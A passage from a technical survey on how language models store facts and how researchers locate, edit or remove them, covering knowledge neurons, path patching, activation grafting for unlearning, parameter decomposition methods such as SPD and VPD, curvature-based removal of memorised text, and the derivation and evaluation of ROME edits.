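Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is a fraction α of w̄. The gradient measures how strongly this probability responds to a small change in the activation. Adding up these responses from zero to the normal activation gives P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if this neuron alone were switched off.

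A neuron may also score highly because it helps with the grammar of one sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most wordings. This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, while doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

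Dai and colleagues set the small number of neurons themselves, by adjusting the required share of wordings for each relation until the average was between two and five. Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues, using causal tracing, found the middle layers important at the subject's name. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the model produces its answer.

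*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probabilities BERT gave to plural words such as "these" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plurals.

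Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The "scattered" example supports this reading for one neuron, but a model could hold a fact and also be sensitive to word frequency. Their tests of the model's final choices are stronger evidence against storage in a few neurons. Changing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, they cite tests on other models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the requested answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases. If a handful of neurons held a fact, changing them should alter the answer much more reliably. The results fit better with Shone and Dunlap's finding that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong.

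*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) nevertheless uses the activity of these neurons as a sign that a model is recalling a fact. This also requires assuming that the same neurons express the fact in every context.

### Looking up the subject and extracting the answer

The model reads "Space Needle" at one position and has to produce "Seattle" at another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information gets from one to the other in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Only attention can move information between positions, so they prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of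 the prompt, which contains the relation, in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore receives the relation first, then the information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token to see what its hidden state contains by then. They measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Early MLP layers thus add far more attributes of the subject to the residual stream than any one question needs.

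Attention layers then usually extract the requested attribute. For 68% of the queries in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote a vector to the last token whose top-ranked word was the model's final answer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. The weights of a single attention head linked the subject's name to the answer in 30% of these extractions. Some associations may therefore be stored partly in attention weights, outside the MLP layers that Meng and colleagues edited.

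Path patching can separate the two stages more precisely. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the patched component, so its effect combines many routes through the network. Path patching measures one route, from a sender to a receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives the procedure:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold the other attention heads at their original values and record the activation that the receiver computes.
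3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's activation to the recorded value, and measure the output.

Because the other heads stay fixed in the second step, the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through them.

In 2023, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind used path patching to study how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football whose sport the model identified correctly. At the end of the prompt, they replaced each component's output with its output for an athlete from another sport, but only along the direct path to the model's answer. Only a few components had much effect. Several were attention heads that attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important head, in layer 16, depended mainly on the outputs of earlier MLP layers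 at that token.

The team then tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. They built a linear classifier from the weights of the layer-16 head and the output vectors for the three sports. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The same classifier identified the sport from layer 6 with about 90% accuracy. Removing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards reduced accuracy only slightly, which left MLP layers 2 to 6 to do most of the lookup. With these simplifications combined, accuracy was 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6 and up to 94% when it included more layers.

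The lookup also worked fairly well when the input was only the athlete's name. The team could not trace the lookup to one layer or to particular neurons. They studied only one kind of fact, with three possible answers, but their division into lookup and extraction agrees with what Geva and colleagues found across many relations. An edit that disabled only the head that extracts the sport would suppress the fact without erasing it.

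### Grafting a state into a model that never learned the fact

In the causal tracing experiments, the model that receives the restored state already has the fact in its weights. A clean state at "Needle" might therefore restore the answer "Seattle" either because it contains that answer or because it contains only the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by using a second model that had never learned the fact. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and another copy, the retrained reference, on all but the 5% in the forget set. They gave both models the same question and the same start of an answer. At one layer, they copied the last token's hidden state from the first model into the reference, which ran the remaining layers with its own weights.

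The reference model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly without a graft and all of them with one. It presumably got the 61% right because many answer tokens follow from grammar or the preceding words. The model had never been exposed to the facts, so the information it needed for the remaining tokens must have come from the graft.

Kim and colleagues measure how early the graft begins to work, since success at the last layer would show little when little else remains to be done there but turn the vector into a word. For each token, they define a boundary as the earliest layer at which grafting succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. Beyond this boundary, the reference model can read out the answer just as well as the model that learned the fact. They call the computation up to the boundary formation and the rest readout, and argue that unlearning should disrupt only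 formation.

The depth of the boundary varied widely between inputs. That is a problem for methods such as RMU, which choose one layer for the whole forget set. For some inputs, the chosen layer will come before the answer has formed, and for others it will fall among layers that only read it out.

Kim and colleagues grafted only the state at the last token, so the boundary does not mark where the model looks up the fact. Below the boundary, the fact may already be present at an earlier token, such as the end of the subject's name, but attention has not yet copied it to the last token. Formation, as Kim and colleagues use the term, therefore covers both the lookup and the extraction that Geva and colleagues describe.

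Finding the boundary this way requires a reference model, which is normally unavailable. Kim and colleagues instead use the logit lens and take the earliest layer from which the answer stays ranked first. The logit lens located the boundary more accurately than the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens. The researchers suspect that the other two lenses can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it.

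### Several routes to the same answer

Even a successful activation swap doesn't show which weights produced the swapped-in activations. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) addresses this by moving weights, rather than activations, between models. For facts learned in fine-tuning, it traces one route of recall partly to the MLP layers and the attention output matrices at the final token. Causal tracing had led researchers to focus mainly on the subject's last token.

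A fact can have more than one such route. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that factual recall combines several independent mechanisms, whose contributions to the right answer add up. Suppose three components each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", and the next-highest city scores 3. Switching off any one component leaves "Seattle" with 4, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who counts only changed answers would conclude that none of the three matters.

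Measuring the score instead of the answer would reveal the loss of 2 points, unless another component makes up for it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components began to contribute once an earlier one was disabled. In that case, switching off a component that the model normally uses may appear to have no effect.

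### Patching a single direction

A concept may lie along a direction that doesn't match any neuron, so researchers also patch single directions. They replace the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction and leave the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. In normal use, the input reaches the output only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input, so they call it dormant.

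Inputs 1 and 5 differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each value.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as if the patched direction carried the input. But h₃ hasn't changed, and no real input could produce the hidden state in the last row.

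Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over a drink. The model has to name the recipient, "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to act as though it encoded which name came first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 47%. Yet patching the whole layer, including that direction, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the 47% reduction shrank to 13.5%. The same test changed the effect of a direction in the residual stream much less, from a 141% reduction to 128%. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

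Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these cases. They point out that h₃, which does carry the input, fails the same test, because the output weights are (0, 2, 1) and part of the direction (0, 0, 1) also cannot reach the output. Removing that part makes a patch from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half the log-odds is still large for one component when several contribute to the answer.

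The reply shows that the test can reject a direction the network really uses, so a direction that fails isn't necessarily an illusion. But it doesn't account for the difference in GPT-2 between patching one direction and patching the whole layer that contains it. The first result alone would suggest that the layer passes on the order of the names, but the second suggests that the layer contributes little in normal use.

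The same problem affects edits to weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP layer is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the layer's weights, the kind of edit that Meng and colleagues used to rewrite facts. Such an edit could make the model answer "Paris" by activating a dormant route, even if the layer never stored the link to Seattle. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is why these edits also work in layers where causal tracing does not place the fact, as Hase and colleagues found.

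## Splitting the weights themselves into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights because activation patching doesn't identify which weights are behind an answer. It splits a network's parameters into many parts that add up to the original, and the goal is for each part to do one job. If one part linked the Space Needle to Seattle, a researcher could subtract it without changing the rest of the network.

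*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may span many neurons in several layers. But all the network's weights, listed in order, form one long vector, and the paper contends that a single vector of that length implements the fact. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output. On other inputs, removing the vector should have no effect.

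### What makes a good decomposition

There are endless ways to split a set of weights, just as 10 is 7 + 3 but also 1,000 − 990. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, impose four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Switching off the components that an input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
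- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is stricter than switching off all the unneeded components together and checking the output once, because a useless decomposition would pass that test. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each training input that produces the right output on that input and is declared the only one needed there. A leftover component would then make the total equal the original weights.

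Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 2, and its training inputs are 1 and 3. Component A, for input 1, has the value 2. Component B, for input 3, also has the value 2. The leftover is −2, so the three add up to 2, as they should. For input 1, the network should output 2:

| Components switched on | Total weight | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and leftover | 2 | 2 |
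| A only | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A and leftover | 0 | 0 |

The single check covers only the first two rows, where the output is right. The other two rows show that B and the leftover affect the output, and that their effects cancel only when both are on. For a language model, such a decomposition would be a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it without looking at the model's internals, and it would not work on new text.

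The third requirement also matters for editing. If the model doesn't need its biology components to process an input, deleting any of them shouldn't change how it handles that input.

### Rank-one subcomponents

In the method of Braun and colleagues, each component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. Later methods split each weight matrix separately:

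W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent, and Δ is the weight matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents. Given an activation x, a subcomponent outputs u · (vᵀx). The dot product vᵀx measures how far x extends along the read direction v, and the subcomponent writes that amount along the write direction u. These directions resemble the key and value of an MLP neuron, but both belong to the same matrix and neither has to line up with individual neurons.

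Singular value decomposition (SVD) also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Its pieces are perpendicular to one another, and their number cannot exceed the matrix's smaller dimension. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented three concepts. A matrix that reads from those neurons has at most two singular pieces, so SVD cannot give each concept its own. Parameter decomposition can use three or more pieces. It also accounts for how each piece affects the network's final output on real data, whereas SVD uses only the numbers in the matrix.

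### From attributions to adversarial ablation

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much every component contributed to the output. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the output alone. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models this way. But gradient estimates of a component's importance can be wrong, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. One of those settings was k, and nobody would know the right value in advance for a real model.

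In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the estimates with a direct test of what one can remove. An auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.6, the method can reduce the subcomponent by at most 40%. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network until the masked model gives the same outputs as the original. A penalty on g prevents the auxiliary network from declaring everything necessary.

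This stochastic version, SPD, recovered the mechanisms of every toy model it was tested on, including some on which APD had failed. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers and found subcomponents in GPT-2 Small for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination. After training with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues could find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal made the outputs worse than random. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in April 2026, therefore also searches for harmful masks during training. The search adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the masked model's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's, and training then reduces that difference. The full loss has five terms:

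loss = β₁ · adversarial error + β₂ · random-mask error + β₃ · importance penalty + β₄ · frequency penalty + β₅ · size of Δ

Both errors are KL divergences between the original and masked predictions. The importance penalty sums |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents, and the β values set the weight of each term.

The frequency penalty discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. A rank-one subcomponent can perform two unrelated computations, for example one when vᵀx is positive and another when it is negative. Splitting it would not lower the importance penalty, because one of the halves would be needed wherever the whole was. The frequency penalty is roughly s · log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens in a batch that need the subcomponent. Splitting a subcomponent needed on 8 tokens into two needed on 4 tokens each therefore lowers this penalty from 8 · log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 · 4 · log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6.

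### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers but left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. On average, a single token position needed 205 of these, or about 2%.

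Removing only Δ and leaving all subcomponents on raised the prediction error only slightly, from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero raised it to 2.94. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these subcomponents leave out a substantial part of what it learned later.

Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. To predict the closing bracket after "< u , v", the model relies heavily on two of them in its later MLP layers. Removing one lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. A set of 14 subcomponents could make the prediction when everything else was off, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. For a closely related prediction, a search for a set that was robust to such masks kept 162 subcomponents. The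 set of 14 includes some of the main steps, but someone who relied on it to edit the model would miss most of the weights involved.

The usual alternative for studying MLP computation is a transcoder, a wide network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, with only a few features active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is similar but reconstructs its own input. Because a transcoder replaces the layer with a different network, finding a feature in it doesn't directly identify which original weights to change. A VPD subcomponent is part of the original weight matrix, so one can subtract it from that matrix.

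VPD reproduced the model's predictions with fewer active pieces than transcoders did when each method used its standard training objective, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives. The methods differed more clearly when they changed the number of available pieces. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, splitting broad ones into narrower ones, while VPD kept between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents in regular use as the number available grew eightfold.

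Repeated decompositions can find a similar number of subcomponents without finding the same ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from a different random start, the best-matching read and write directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because many different sets of rank-one pieces can add up to a mechanism that requires several. But it also means a single subcomponent isn't necessarily a natural unit of the network.

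### How robust a decomposition should be

Adversarial ablation can also test a finished decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst masks on a batch of 128 texts, reducing subcomponents only as far as their causal importance allowed. If the decomposition were perfect, the predictions would stay the same no matter how long the search ran.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
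|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 40 means that the masked model assigns almost no probability to words that were likely under the original. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore essential.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that superposition makes complete robustness too strict a standard. For example, 100 unused subcomponents might each shift a score by 0.1, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. A search that removed only the 50 downward shifts would raise the score by 5, even though the model wasn't meaningfully using any of them.

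To limit this effect, the test applies the same masks to every text in the batch. Interference varies from text to text, so masks that exploit it on one text should do little on the others. The figures in the table come from this restricted test, so random interference probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better decompositions could be much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on what data. Someone might plausibly delete everything specific to biology, for example, but not a combination of components tuned over hundreds of steps to cause damage.

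### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Bushnaq and colleagues tested editing by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edited model should predict "o" after a colon that begins an emoticon and behave as before after any other colon. The colon alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the edit had to act on the model's internal recognition of emoticons.

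They found six subcomponents in the second matrix of the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and to little else. They chose one, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u:

W′ = W − (u + α · û) vᵀ

Here û is the direction that the output layer associates with the token "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula replaces uvᵀ in the matrix with −α · ûvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because vᵀx is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon. For example, with α = 3 and vᵀx = −2, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units along the "o" direction.

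The team measured how strongly the edited model predicted "o" after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, they computed the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions, first on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, then on all text where the subcomponent was not needed.

Low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable matrix to the same weight matrix, served as a comparison. Their training rewarded the prediction "o" and penalised changes on the surrounding tokens. Adapters trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off than the manual edit when measured near emoticons, but not across the whole dataset. Those trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

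The manual edit required no such training, which could be an advantage when labelled examples are scarce. In this experiment, though, the adapters' training examples came from the decomposition, which had marked the tokens where the chosen subcomponent was needed. A decomposition might therefore help collect training data even if the final edit uses an adapter.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Many facts may have no such subcomponents. The edit also provides little evidence about removal. It left the other five emoticon subcomponents in place, and the team did not test whether the model still encoded the emoticons it used to predict. A strong push towards "o" can override those predictions without erasing the information behind them. The edit's success is good evidence that v detects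 emoticons, but not that the old write direction stored anything important, because the new one would work either way.

### Deleting a memorised completion

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, did try removing subcomponents. Their variant decomposes only the weights involved in chosen prompts, which makes it practical to use on larger models. On those prompts, the subcomponents must reproduce the output without Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays on and does the rest of the computation. The ordinary text is essential because, when they decomposed the model using the prompts alone, deleting any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects elsewhere.

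Vigouroux and Sharkey's prompts were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its token matrices, the method found 248 subcomponents. Some affected only one of the completions, and deleting these made the model lose that completion while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The training objective was not designed to produce subcomponents that could be rewired, so the swap is stronger evidence than deletion that they carry the association.

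These were short memorised sequences, which Vigouroux and Sharkey consider a relatively easy case. They also judged the erasure by the model's output, so they could have missed a second copy of the association that doesn't normally affect the output.

The four requirements do not rule out such a copy. If two components can each supply "np" by themselves, the decomposition can mark one as needed and the other as unneeded, because switching off the second in any combination changes nothing while the first is on. The penalty on importance favours this solution. Deleting the component marked as needed would then leave the other able to supply "np".

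To see whether this happens, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number through two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. They then looked for hidden backups in their real decompositions by checking whether removing a subcomponent did less damage in the full model than in the isolated circuit. They found no sign of a backup for the Python completions, but the check can detect only some kinds of redundancy. In another experiment, on CSS, the language that describes the layout of web pages, the check gave preliminary evidence of missing pieces.

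In that experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted 1,638 subcomponents from the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed. Run by themselves, these predicted CSS much as the full model did but failed on every other language tested. Deleting all 1,638 could not remove the model's knowledge of CSS alone, because many also process other text. They therefore selected subcomponents that rarely respond outside CSS, such as one for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting these one at a time harmed CSS predictions and left other languages unchanged. The set of weights that is enough to perform a skill can therefore be much larger than the set that can be deleted to impair it without harming other skills.

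### Larger models

Both of these decomposed models are tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to pick out the one that did not. It chose correctly 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

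Cao and colleagues also used a separately trained sparse autoencoder to identify features of the matrix's output, then deleted the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature. They compared the change in that feature with the change in all others. By this measure, deleting VPD's subcomponents was no more precise than deleting the same number at random.

Their own method trains a sparse autoencoder and the weight decomposition together, so that each activation feature switches one weight component on or off. It also checks the reconstruction at the matrix's output instead of the network's. Its intruder scores ranged from 57% to 68%, and its edits to single features were 2.7 to 6.7 times as precise as random edits. Even in the best case, on Qwen-3-8B, the target feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features by the team's measure.

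VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so different settings might have improved its scores. Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's subcomponents about as interpretable as transcoder features in their four-layer model. But this result, and the precision of the Python edits, may not carry over to models with billions of parameters.

### Separating memorised text by loss curvature

A coarser way of splitting the weights already works at that scale. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sort directions in the weights by how much of the training data depends on them, rather than looking for the components of a particular fact.

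The measure is curvature, which is how sharply the prediction error rises as the weights move in a given direction. A memorised text typically depends on precise weights, so the error on that text curves sharply in some directions, but these directions differ from text to text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 1. When curvature is averaged over a large dataset, the directions used for memorised texts therefore look flat compared with those used for shared skills.

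Computing the curvature for every pair of weights is impossible in a large model. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two tables for each weight matrix W:

A = average of a · aᵀ

G = average of d · dᵀ

Here a is the activation entering the matrix and d is the gradient of the loss at its output. Each table has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues that measure how large the activations or gradients typically are along them. Pairing an output direction pᵢ from G with an input direction qⱼ from A gives a rank-one piece of the matrix:

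W = sum of (pᵢᵀ W qⱼ) · pᵢqⱼᵀ over all i and j

The estimated curvature of a piece is the product of its two eigenvalues. The edit keeps the highest-curvature pieces until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and deletes the rest. Unlike in VPD, these pieces do not depend on the input, and nothing in the method encourages each one to have a single meaning.

Merullo and colleagues edited three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They tested it on passages from its training data that it could recite, giving it 64 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 48. They also tested it on well-known historical quotations. They compared the edit with deleting the smallest SVD pieces and with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so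 lower is better.

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on passages similar to those in the first test, but its effect carried over poorly to the quotations. The curvature edit generalised much better, even though the team used memorised examples only to choose the layers, not to choose which pieces to delete. The SVD edit did almost as well on this model, but the version with 1 billion parameters recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

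An experiment with image classifiers gives better evidence that the edit separates memorised content from general skill. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a classifier can learn only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier reproduced the false label for 81.6% of these images and gave the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it reproduced the false label for 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently the classifier's general skill had already equipped it to recognise the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had overridden that skill.

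The separation was less clean in the language model. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a source text to consult, but only 74–86% on questions that require recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Deleting low-curvature directions reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The method therefore cannot target a chosen fact, because it removes many rarely used facts together and may leave a common one intact.

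Some of the memorised text could also still be recovered. When the researchers shifted the position at which the prompt began, the edited model recited an average of 13.3 tokens verbatim, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

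## Rewriting single facts at the traced layers

Deleting low-curvature weights removes many rare facts at once. Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME) to change one fact and leave the rest alone. ROME rewrites a single MLP matrix in the region that causal tracing had pointed to. They intended it mainly as a test of whether the middle MLP layers store facts.

### Deriving the ROME update

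If the MLP layer's second matrix, W, is an associative memory, editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris requires a key k* that represents the Space Needle and a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris".

The method computes the key and the value before changing any weights. It obtains the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, recording the activity inside the MLP layer at the name's last token, and averaging the results. It then uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

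What remains is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of K and V are the stored keys and values, the problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

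ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W cancels VKᵀ. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The constraint Ŵk* = v* determines Λ. The change is a rank-one matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use that form to identify the edited layer. The matrix C, the covariance of the keys, records which directions the stored keys use. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

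Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The old value is Wk* = (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ by k*ᵀ and adding the result to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

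The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to k* and keeps its value. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k*, so its value moves by 0.6 times Λ. In a language model, this key might belong to another Seattle landmark, which the edit would push towards Paris.

The matrix C lets the formula minimise the total of such damage by shifting it from common keys to rare ones. Suppose stored keys lie along (0.6, 0.8) so often that C is ten times as large in that direction as in the perpendicular one. The same calculation then moves the value for (0.6, 0.8) by only about 0.09 times the difference between v* and Wk*. But the value for (0, 1), which did not change before, moves by 0.64 times that difference in the opposite direction.

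### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They repeat this comparison with reworded prompts. They also test whether the model still gives the old answer a higher probability for neighbouring subjects where that answer is true, such as the Louvre after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower outside Paris.

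| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Old answer preferred for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing of knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. When Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens, ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which matched the average result of causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

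The edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", and changing that completion requires a separate edit.

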